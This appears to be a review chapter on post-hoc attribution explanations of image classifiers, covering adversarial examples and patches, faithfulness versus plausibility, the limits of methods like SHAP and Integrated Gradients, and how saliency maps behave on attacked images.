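# Post-hoc explanations of adversarially manipulated classifier outputs

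## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and explanations made after the fact

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list of classes. A post-hoc explanation is an account of that label that a separate method computes afterwards. Developers use these explanations to find out why a model makes mistakes or whether it is biased, and doctors might use them to decide how much to trust a prediction. Security researchers have also hoped that good explanations would help detect when an attacker has deliberately altered a picture to make a classifier mislabel it.

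In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) start with a photograph of a French bulldog that a standard network labels correctly. They replace a square in the top-left corner, about 8% of the image, with a pattern computed to change the label. The network then labels the image "soccer ball", although the dog is unchanged. The researchers had picked "soccer ball" at random from the 999 wrong classes, without regard to the photograph.

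An explanation of the label "soccer ball" here could be a causal account or a justification. A causal account describes what in the input and the model produced the label. In this case, the pixels in the corner raised the score for "soccer ball". A justification would be evidence that the picture really shows a soccer ball, and there is none, because it shows a dog. When a label is correct, the same features usually provide both kinds of explanation. The ears that raise the score for "French bulldog", for example, are also decent evidence of a French bulldog. People therefore rarely have to decide which kind they are asking for unless something like the patch separates the two.

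### From pixels to a label

The network in the bulldog case takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. It puts these numbers through many multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, using weights fixed during training, and produces a class score (or logit) for each class. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes in its standard version. A final step called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all 1,000, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The label is the class with the largest number.

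Some class always gets the highest score, however odd the picture, so an attacker only has to raise one class's score above the others. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Patch* that a photograph may contain several objects, but the training data count only one label as true, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient object. They believe their patches work by being more salient than any real object.

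### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, state the usual definition as two conditions: people do not notice the change, so the input's true class stays the same, and the model's predicted class changes. Without the first condition, the definition would include painting over a picture of a dog until it shows a soccer ball, even though a model that then predicted "soccer ball" would be correct.

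Researchers can't ask a person about every altered picture, so they limit the size of the change instead. The most common limit is on the max norm, ‖*x̃* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε, where *x* is the original input and *x̃* is the altered one. This means that no single number in the input may change by more than ε. A standard choice of ε for ImageNet is 4/255, which lets each colour value shift by at most four steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

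In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to argue that very small changes to an input can be enough to change a classifier's output. If every input value moves by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative, each change raises the score. The total rise is ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image even though ε stays the same. In their best-known ImageNet demonstration, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. With that ε, changing all the inputs of a linear model with 150,528 inputs raises the score by about 1,050 times the average weight size, compared with 0.007 times for changing a single input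 of average weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method moves every input value by ε in the direction calculated to increase the model's error. On handwritten digits, with a much looser bound of 0.25, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. A high score for the winning class therefore does not guarantee that the label is correct.

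Defences have improved since then, but they can lower accuracy on clean images. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 30 ImageNet models trained this way and found an average accuracy of 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack at the 4/255 bound. Their clean accuracy was about 8.5 points below that of the same architectures with ordinary training. In Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the accuracy of the best of four robust classifiers fell from 79.7% to 62.3% under attack. Large commercial systems are also vulnerable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes altered images that mislead production models that take both images and text.

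A patch attack uses a different kind of limit. The attacker may change pixels as much as they like, but only inside a small region. Formally there is a mask, a grid with ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else; the attacked image takes the attacker's pattern where the mask is one and the original photograph where it is zero. Brown and colleagues computed their pattern by maximising the target class's log-probability on average over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that the same patch would work almost anywhere. Then they printed it. A network that had labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay next to the banana. Pasting in a picture of an actual toaster worked far less well, so whatever the patch supplies, it is more than a likeness. (A person can see the sticker perfectly well, of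 course. What survives of the usual definition is that the true class of the main object stays the same.)

The patch is well suited to testing explanations because the attacker changes only a square in the corner, so everything that separates the correctly labelled picture from the mislabelled one lies inside that square. When an attacker instead nudges all 150,528 numbers in the image, any part of it may carry some of the cause, and a correct explanation does not have to mark any particular place. Subramanya and colleagues chose patches for this reason, and they concede that fooling an explanation with a spread-out change does not necessarily show that the explanation is wrong.

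### What a post-hoc explanation is

*SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a systematization of attacks on explanations, considers methods applied to an existing model, one input at a time. Some of these methods read the model's weights, while others only send it inputs and look at the outputs. Either way, the explanation is calculated separately from the label. This lets the methods work on models that weren't designed to be explained, but it also means that the explanation can diverge from the calculation that produced the label, and an attacker can exploit the difference. This can't happen with a small decision tree, because the path through the tree is both the explanation and the calculation that produces the label.

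The explanation is usually an attribution map, which gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to the output. For images, people draw the map as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, usually with one score per pixel (the average or the largest of the scores for its three colour values). Some methods compute the scores from derivatives, while others cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Other forms of explanation include typical examples of the predicted class, if-then rules, and counterfactuals such as "the bank would have approved this loan at a higher income".

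An attribution map is usually computed for one class score, so the maps for "soccer ball" and "French bulldog" can differ on the same photograph without either being wrong. Vadillo and colleagues repeat a common criticism that such maps pick out the relevant parts of the input without showing how the model processes them. In the bulldog case, even the best possible map would be a bright square in the top-left corner, showing an investigator where to look but not why the model scores that pattern as a ball.

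### Faithful and plausible

Whether the bright square is a good explanation depends on whether we judge it by faithfulness or plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two. The bright square is a faithful but limited explanation of the output, and it gives people no convincing reason to believe the label "soccer ball".

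Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator attached to a classifier. Developers train the generator on explanations written by people, and it learns to produce similar ones. Given the bulldog photograph and the label "soccer ball", it might well mention a round shape with black and white panels. That explanation would sound plausible, but nothing in the generator's training ties it to what happened inside the classifier.

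For the opposite case, go back to Goodfellow and colleagues and a model they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It is a logistic regression, which has one weight per pixel and one constant, and those numbers settle every output completely. No more faithful account of the model could exist than a list of them. Yet when the researchers displayed the signs of the weights as a picture, it did not look to a human eye as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. (The picture was accurate enough to attack with: shifting each pixel by 0.25 according to those signs took the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.)

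There is little reason to expect the two standards to converge as classifiers become more robust. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. A network can resist small changes to an image and still classify images by features that people would not use, in which case a faithful explanation of its labels might look strange.

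Asking people whether explanations seem right is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the explanations that highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though every highlight was meaningless. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give for the true label, because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

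They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model or region of inputs. That seems sensible, but nobody has settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Patches partly avoid this problem for images, since the experimenter knows where the change is and doesn't have to rely on anyone's intuition.

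### What attackers can aim at, and what they can change

When a system reports both a label and an explanation, an attacker can target either or both. Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what happens to the label and what happens to the explanation. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the bulldog photograph.

| Attack | Label | Explanation | What the system might report |
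|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | altered | ignored | "Soccer ball", with whatever map the method happens to produce |
| Explanation-preserving | altered | preserved | "Soccer ball", with the map that the original photograph had |
| Prediction-preserving | preserved | altered | "French bulldog", with a map that marks the background |
| Dual | altered | altered | "Soccer ball", with a map that suits the attacker |

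They call every row except prediction-only an explanation-aware attack. (Preserving both the label and the explanation is not an attack.) The ordinary patch on the bulldog photograph is prediction-only, as are most adversarial examples in the wider literature.

Researchers have built working versions of the others. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) forces a chosen label on recordings such as heart traces while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. The attack targets auditors' assumption that a stable, sensible-looking explanation means a trustworthy decision. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) corrupts the explanation but leaves the label unchanged, in models that link images with text. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates a dual attack in which an Android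 malware detector labels malicious apps harmless and highlights harmless features to match. Vadillo and colleagues argue that this last combination is especially useful to an attacker because an explanation that fits the wrong label can make a person more confident in it.

How much of this an attacker can do depends on what they have access to. The weakest attacker can change only the input, within a size bound or a mask. Someone who supplies or tampers with the model can alter its weights, but the buyer will notice unless its accuracy on test data stays close to normal or its answers stay close to those of the original model. The malware attack combines both kinds of access, since the attacker modifies the model in advance so that it misbehaves when a trigger appears in the input. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) altered the explanations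 of two ImageNet networks by changing only the images, and they needed to see the networks' predictions and explanations but not their weights.

The strongest attacker in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme controls the whole system that reports the explanation, and may be the company that runs it. For example, a lender that uses a biased model to decide on loans could also keep a set of unbiased models. For each applicant, it could pick the unbiased model whose output is closest to the biased model's decision and compute the explanation from that. The applicant would then receive the biased model's decision with an explanation that may be entirely faithful to a different model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, reports experiments in which detecting such manipulation from outside took an impractically large number of user queries.

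## What attribution methods compute and what they leave out

The best-known attribution methods all give each feature a number, but the numbers mean different things. In the formulas, *f*(*x*) is the score of the chosen class (such as "soccer ball") for input *x*, *xᵢ* is one value in that input, and φᵢ is the attribution of *xᵢ*. Most of the formulas follow Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

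### Six methods

Gradient saliency is the simplest. The attribution is the derivative of the score:

φᵢ = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*xᵢ*

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel measures how quickly the score would change if that pixel's value moved very slightly and everything else stayed the same. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. The main weakness is saturation. The score may level off once there is plenty of evidence for the class, and then a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero.

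Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the value itself:

φᵢ = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*xᵢ*

In a linear model, the gradient for a pixel is its weight, so multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so the product only roughly estimates how much the score would drop if the pixel were set to zero.

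Integrated Gradients averages the slope over a whole path. The user picks a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information (often a black image), and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual input:

φᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

In practice, a program takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. In each step, the score changes by roughly the sum of every pixel's slope times the change in its value. Each pixel's attribution is the sum of its own contributions across all steps, so the attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the difference between the two scores. This is the sum rule, which papers often call completeness. Gradient saliency does not satisfy it, and gradient times input satisfies it only for linear models.

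The baseline makes a large difference. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, because *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* is zero, even if the model relies on a dog's dark nose. For the bulldog with the patch, one could use the original photograph as the baseline. Every pixel outside the corner would then get exactly zero, and the pixels inside it would share the whole rise in the "soccer ball" score. (Someone who has only the attacked picture can't do this, of course.)

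Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids *A*ᵏ, called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. As Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues set out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the method first gives each grid a weight and then adds the grids up:

αₖ = average over positions of ∂*f*/∂*A*ᵏ

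map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

The result is a coarse heatmap of where patterns favouring the class occurred. It does not obey the sum rule because the last step discards all negative values.

LIME needs no access to the model's insides. It divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of them masked out, and records the model's score for each copy. Then it fits a linear model to those scores. If *zₖ* is 1 when superpixel *k* is visible and 0 when it is masked, LIME looks for the weights βₖ that minimise the average of

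(*f*(*z*) − β₀ − Σₖ βₖ*zₖ*)² + λ Σₖ βₖ²

where *f*(*z*) is the score for the masked copy and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Each βₖ is roughly how much the score rises, on average, when that superpixel is visible. Nothing in the fit forces the weights to obey the sum rule.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Imagine the features joining the input one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it joins:

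φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *d* is the number of features, *S* ranges over the sets of features that exclude *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only the features in *S* present, minus the score with none present. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that obeys the sum rule, gives interchangeable features equal values, gives zero to features that never change the score, and adds each feature's values when two score functions are added.

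Calculating Shapley values exactly requires 2ᵈ values of *v*, over a million for 20 features, so SHAP methods usually estimate the Shapley values instead. One such method, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but weights the masked copies differently and imposes the sum rule as a constraint. It gives the exact Shapley values if it is run over every possible mask. The user still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The usual choice is to replace the feature's value with values from other examples, which can produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

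### Places and weights

A map for a correct label, like the bright square over the patch, doesn't show what the model detected in the highlighted region. Suppose a map for "French bulldog" is brightest over the dog's head. That map is equally consistent with a network that responds to the ears, the flat nose, or the texture of the fur. People who look at it tend to assume the network used whichever of these features they would have used themselves.

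The map also leaves out how the model combined the features. Sarpong and Commey show how attributions work with a tiny model, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, at the input (1, 1). Both features have to be present for the score to rise above zero. Two other models, one in which either feature is enough and one that averages the two, also score 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Model | Score if one feature goes to zero | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values |
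|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: *x*₁*x*₂ | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Either enough: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Average: (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | ½ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The two methods that satisfy the sum rule give all three models the same attributions, although removing a feature eliminates the score in one model and has no effect in another. The gradient differs between the models, but it is zero for both features in the second, which is another case of saturation. Researchers have extended both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values to score pairs of features, which would distinguish these models. But an image with 150,528 input values has more than 11 billion pairs, too many for anyone to read on a map.

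### Maps of broken models

A shallow map can still be faithful within its limits, but only if it depends on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether popular methods met even this requirement. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working back through 17 blocks until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

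In a second test, they shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map of what it relies on should look quite different from the map of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomized. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures very similar to these maps.

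With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions, and the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately. But when the researchers ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. This is because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. Wherever a digit's background is black, the product is zero whatever the model does, so the digit's shape stays visible in the map.

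Whether a saliency method appears to fail a randomization test can depend on whether one compares signed values or visible outlines. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified responds to randomized weights. That fits the 2018 results for signed values, but a doctor looking at a heatmap mostly sees the outline. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) repairs gradient times input so that, for a network trained on random labels, the shape of a handwritten 3 no longer shows in the map.

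The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that turned the model's weights into random noise would pass. Even so, by the count in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested in 2018 passed fully.

### Maps that change with the settings

Many methods also have settings that users must choose, usually with little guidance. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen kept the images and models fixed and varied only these settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were two standard networks and an adversarially trained version of each.

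LIME's maps often changed when it was rerun with a different random seed, which only determines which superpixels are masked. Another method slides a grey or black square across the picture and records how far the classifier's score falls at each position. On a test picture of a tennis ball 19 pixels wide, the region it marked grew with the size of the square. On a ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map because covering so little of the ball barely affected the score. Changing the square's width by one pixel hardly altered the maps, but it shifted their localization scores by about 10% of the average in the standard networks. Users can't choose the right size unless they already know how big the important object or feature is.

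Smoothing can also mislead. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner map. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, the maps for a standard network increasingly resembled the plain gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart, a model with different weights. Across the settings the researchers tested, the accuracy of explanations varied 2.4 times less on average for adversarially trained networks, so some of the instability comes from the model rather than the method.

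### What users can infer from the numbers

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't show whether increasing a feature would raise the model's score, and no choice of settings fixes this. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.6 and a baseline applicant 0.2, and the two differ only in income. Both methods give income +0.4, because the attribution here depends only on the difference between the two scores. It would be the same whether the score was rising or falling with income at the applicant's current level.

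*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The result covers every method that obeys both the sum rule and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

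The theorem is about a user who sees only the attributions and must decide between two hypotheses about what happens near the input when one feature changes, such as "the score goes up" and "the score goes down". Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each taken over the worst model that fits. Under two assumptions,

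specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attributions and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already meets this limit. The limit requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models with the hypothesised behaviour nearby and straight-line pieces further away. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

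The proof constructs counterexamples. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the sum rule and linearity force a feature's attribution to equal its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. Changing the function only away from the input shifts that average and can produce any attribution. A model that rises with the feature near the input can therefore receive the same attribution as one that falls.

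This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained in the ordinary way. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which way to move a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so tests on larger regions might have given better results.

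Despite the theorem, all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem does not cover gradient saliency, which is reliable for small enough changes because a derivative measures their effect. A user who can run the model can also change a feature and observe how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a model with ten features whose score changes no faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

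The result shows that the inference people draw from attribution numbers fails. It does not rule out methods that satisfy both the sum rule and linearity, as SHAP does. Later papers have misdescribed it. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents it as a proof that the sum rule and linearity cannot coexist.

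There is a real conflict between requirements in Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They prove that no attribution method can have all of the following properties:

- unused inputs get zero;
- the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions;
- the sum rule holds;
- the ranking of the inputs stays the same if the user swaps one baseline for another with the same score.

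Their counterexample uses *F* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the input (1, 0). With the baseline (−1, −1), the attributions are 2 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ ranks higher. With the baseline (1, 1), they are 0 and 1, so *x*₂ ranks higher. *F* is 0 at both baselines, and both sets of attributions correctly add up to 1.

One could reply that the fourth property was never reasonable. Sarpong and Commey argue this way about baselines in general, saying that each answer is valid for its own comparison. That seems mathematically right, but it means that a heatmap has no definite meaning unless its baseline is stated, and that whoever presents the heatmap can influence the ranking.

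Jia and colleagues propose replacing attributions with a small set of information that fully determines the output. For pancreatic cancer, they cut a network's inputs from 5,427 to 83, and its AUC (a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. A doctor can then at least be sure that the network used nothing outside those 83 inputs.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies to rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. If two features are closely correlated, equally good models may rely on either one. A ranking that reflects each model and orders every feature without ties must therefore change when developers retrain with a new random seed. The researchers found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then includes ties.

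### Looking for a flaw nobody suspects

Developers often have the more modest aim of catching a model that relies on something it shouldn't. In one well-known success, LIME showed that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this works when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

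The researchers deliberately trained flawed models. For one, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children in the youngest age group and trained a network to estimate age, so that the tag revealed the age group. For others, they used stripes or a blurred background as the signal. They also ran the experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into the class linked to it, and as normal if the figure was below 10%.

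When the tag was in the picture, the maps for the flawed hand X-ray model marked it. Their similarity to an ideal map, with only the tag highlighted, was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. The maps for the normal model also tended to mark the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored it. None of the methods was reliable for the blur.

To test what happens when the developer doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared the two models' maps on untagged X-rays. They conclude that the maps gave no warning, but the results are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Still, a developer with one model has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

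Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, is stronger evidence. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. With no explanation, the median rating for a flawed model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not people had been warned about possible spurious signals. So the maps lowered people's ratings but didn't lead them to reject the model. Another group got the warning and a different tool, TCAV, which measures how much a concept that the user names, such as stripes, affects a class. Only that group rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

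Maps are more useful for debugging when the developer already suspects a particular visible signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain that signal, for the class it would favour. Because the normal model's maps often marked a harmless tag, it makes sense to then remove the signal and check whether the label changes.

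## What attribution maps show when the label has been attacked

A hospital tag is a visible object in one place, so an attribution map can mark it. Most adversarial changes are invisible and cover the whole image. A made-up linear model, small enough to check by hand, shows how such changes can affect a map.

### A worked illustration

Suppose a model takes an image of 10,000 pixels, multiplies each pixel's value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. It labels the image "object" if the score is positive and "no object" if it is negative. Pixel values can be below 0, as they can in many real networks after developers rescale them. In this image, the object covers 100 pixels, each with the value 1 and the weight +0.01, and every other pixel is 0. The score is 100 × 0.01 = +1, so the label is "object".

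An attacker now moves every pixel by 0.02 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 moves lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, which flips the label.

The gradient map is identical before and after, because the gradient of a linear model is just its list of weights. Gradient times input does change:

| | One object pixel | One background pixel | All 100 object pixels | All 9,900 background pixels |
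|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | +0.01 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| After the attack | +0.0098 | −0.0002 | +0.98 | −1.98 |

Each object pixel's attribution is still 49 times as large in magnitude as each background pixel's. A heatmap would show a bright object on an almost blank background, although the background determines the label. Grouping the pixels into blocks doesn't help, because a block of 100 background pixels totals −0.02, and the object's total is also 49 times as large in magnitude.

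The attributions are correct, and they add up to the score of −1, as the sum rule requires. Comparing pixels one at a time misleads people because the label depends on the total of 9,900 tiny contributions. Someone who had the original picture could use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Every pixel would then get −0.0002, which correctly explains why the score fell by 2, but the map would be a uniform grey.

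In a real network the gradient changes with the input, so an attack can also change the gradient map. Researchers have built attacks with known causes to find out what the maps show in practice.

### Attacks that ignore the explanation

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, confined each attack to one region of a photograph. They used 112 photographs of their own, so none could have been in the training data of the network, Inception v3. They divided each photograph into regions by colour and attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, to make the network label the image "wolf spider". Many of the 608 resulting images came from the same photograph and differed only in where the attack was, so an attribution method couldn't do well by marking only the most eye-catching object.

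The researchers compared gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation and LIME by how well each method's highest-ranked pixels overlapped with the attacked region. All three did clearly better than randomly chosen pixels. LIME usually did best, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3, followed by Guided Backpropagation with 2.06 and gradient saliency with 2.58.

Göpfert and colleagues think LIME and Guided Backpropagation did better because they focus on meaning rather than on raw gradients. LIME's result could also be due to shape. The attacked regions were connected areas of similar colour, as are LIME's superpixels, which gives LIME an advantage before it queries the model. Guided Backpropagation's second place is odd because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. An attack adds fine noise to a region, and a method that mostly redraws an image's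 edges might pick up that noise without explaining the label.

All three methods also marked pixels outside the attacked region, which isn't necessarily an error. The network computes its scores from the whole image, and the attack only has to change which class scores highest, so untouched pixels can still contribute to the scores of both the original class and the new one.

Grad-CAM usually highlights an ordinary adversarial patch. Subramanya and colleagues pasted a patch covering 8.2% of the image into each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the Grad-CAM map for the wrong class on VGG19, a convolutional network. On average, 76.26% of the map's heat fell inside the patch.

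That average may include complete failures, judging by another of their experiments. They made one patch for each of 20 target classes, designed each patch to work on any photograph, and tested the patches on a different network. The "bus" patch caused the network to label 92.6% of the test images "bus", yet it received 0.0% of the heat. The "plant" patch succeeded on 98.7% of the images and received 1.1% of the heat. They had not designed either patch to avoid the map. For 17 of the other 18 classes, the patch received between 47.7% and 98.2% of the heat.

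When the attack covers the whole image, there is no specific region to check the map against, so researchers usually compare the maps of the clean and attacked images. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked VGG16 with three standard methods and made a map for whichever class the network predicted. With every existing explanation method they tried, the clean and attacked maps looked the same. They concede that this could be an advantage, since the maps still highlight the object, but argue that maps should reflect the network's different decisions.

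Gu and Tresp trace the problem to classes whose scores depend on the same pixels. A map for one class shows where that class's score comes from, but not why it is higher than another's. They therefore compute Guided Backpropagation maps for two classes, scale them to the same total and subtract one from the other, keeping only the positive values. For a photograph of a vulture, the resulting map highlighted the head when the network classified it correctly and the wings when an attack changed the label to "kite", another bird of prey. Altering the pixels ranked highest in these maps also restored more of the network's accuracy on attacked images than altering pixels selected using other methods.

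This is decent evidence that the subtraction isolates something relevant to the wrong label, although Gu and Tresp assume that the attacker doesn't know about their method. The subtraction wouldn't help with the linear model above, whose score is already a difference between two labels. That model's map still shows the object because it compares two classes on one picture, rather than the picture before and after the attack.

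An attack may barely change the map for the original class. Subramanya and colleagues attacked about 5,000 photographs with spread-out changes of up to 8/255, then computed Grad-CAM maps for the class the network had predicted before the attack. The maps failed to locate the object 66.68% of the time before the attack and 67.74% after it.

*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a red-winged blackbird that a network labels "red faced cormorant" after an attack. The saliency maps from before and after the attack look much alike. The attack did change the output of a second model, which the researchers trained to predict visible attributes from the network's internal features. Its value for "orange wing" fell and its value for "red head" rose.

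Attributes are easier to read than a heatmap, but they may not match the label. In a test with 200 bird species, a weak attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%. Choosing the species from the predicted attributes instead was 76.9% accurate before the attack, and the attack lowered that by about 20 points. So for at least a quarter of the images, the attributes still indicated the right species when the label was wrong.

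Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, suggest testing the attribution map of an unattacked image by attacking the image. They reason that the attack should mainly change the regions the map marks if the map is reliable. They tried this on a network that looks for lung nodules in chest X-rays. In their example, Grad-CAM marked the area around the nodule's high-contrast border, while LIME marked areas that made no intuitive sense. The change that fooled the network matched neither map, and they conclude that neither method reliably shows the main factors behind the output.

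The test seems too strict on methods that explain only the clean picture. In the linear illustration, the map of the clean picture is entirely correct, yet 99% of the attack's effect comes from pixels that the map leaves blank. The X-ray example does show that a radiologist can't use such a map to tell where the network is vulnerable.

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, tried to recover the original label from the attacked picture. Their method searches for a mask that assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The classifier must give the masked picture a chosen label with high confidence, even with random noise added, and must not give that label to the part the mask removes. The search also favours masks that keep as little of the picture as possible.

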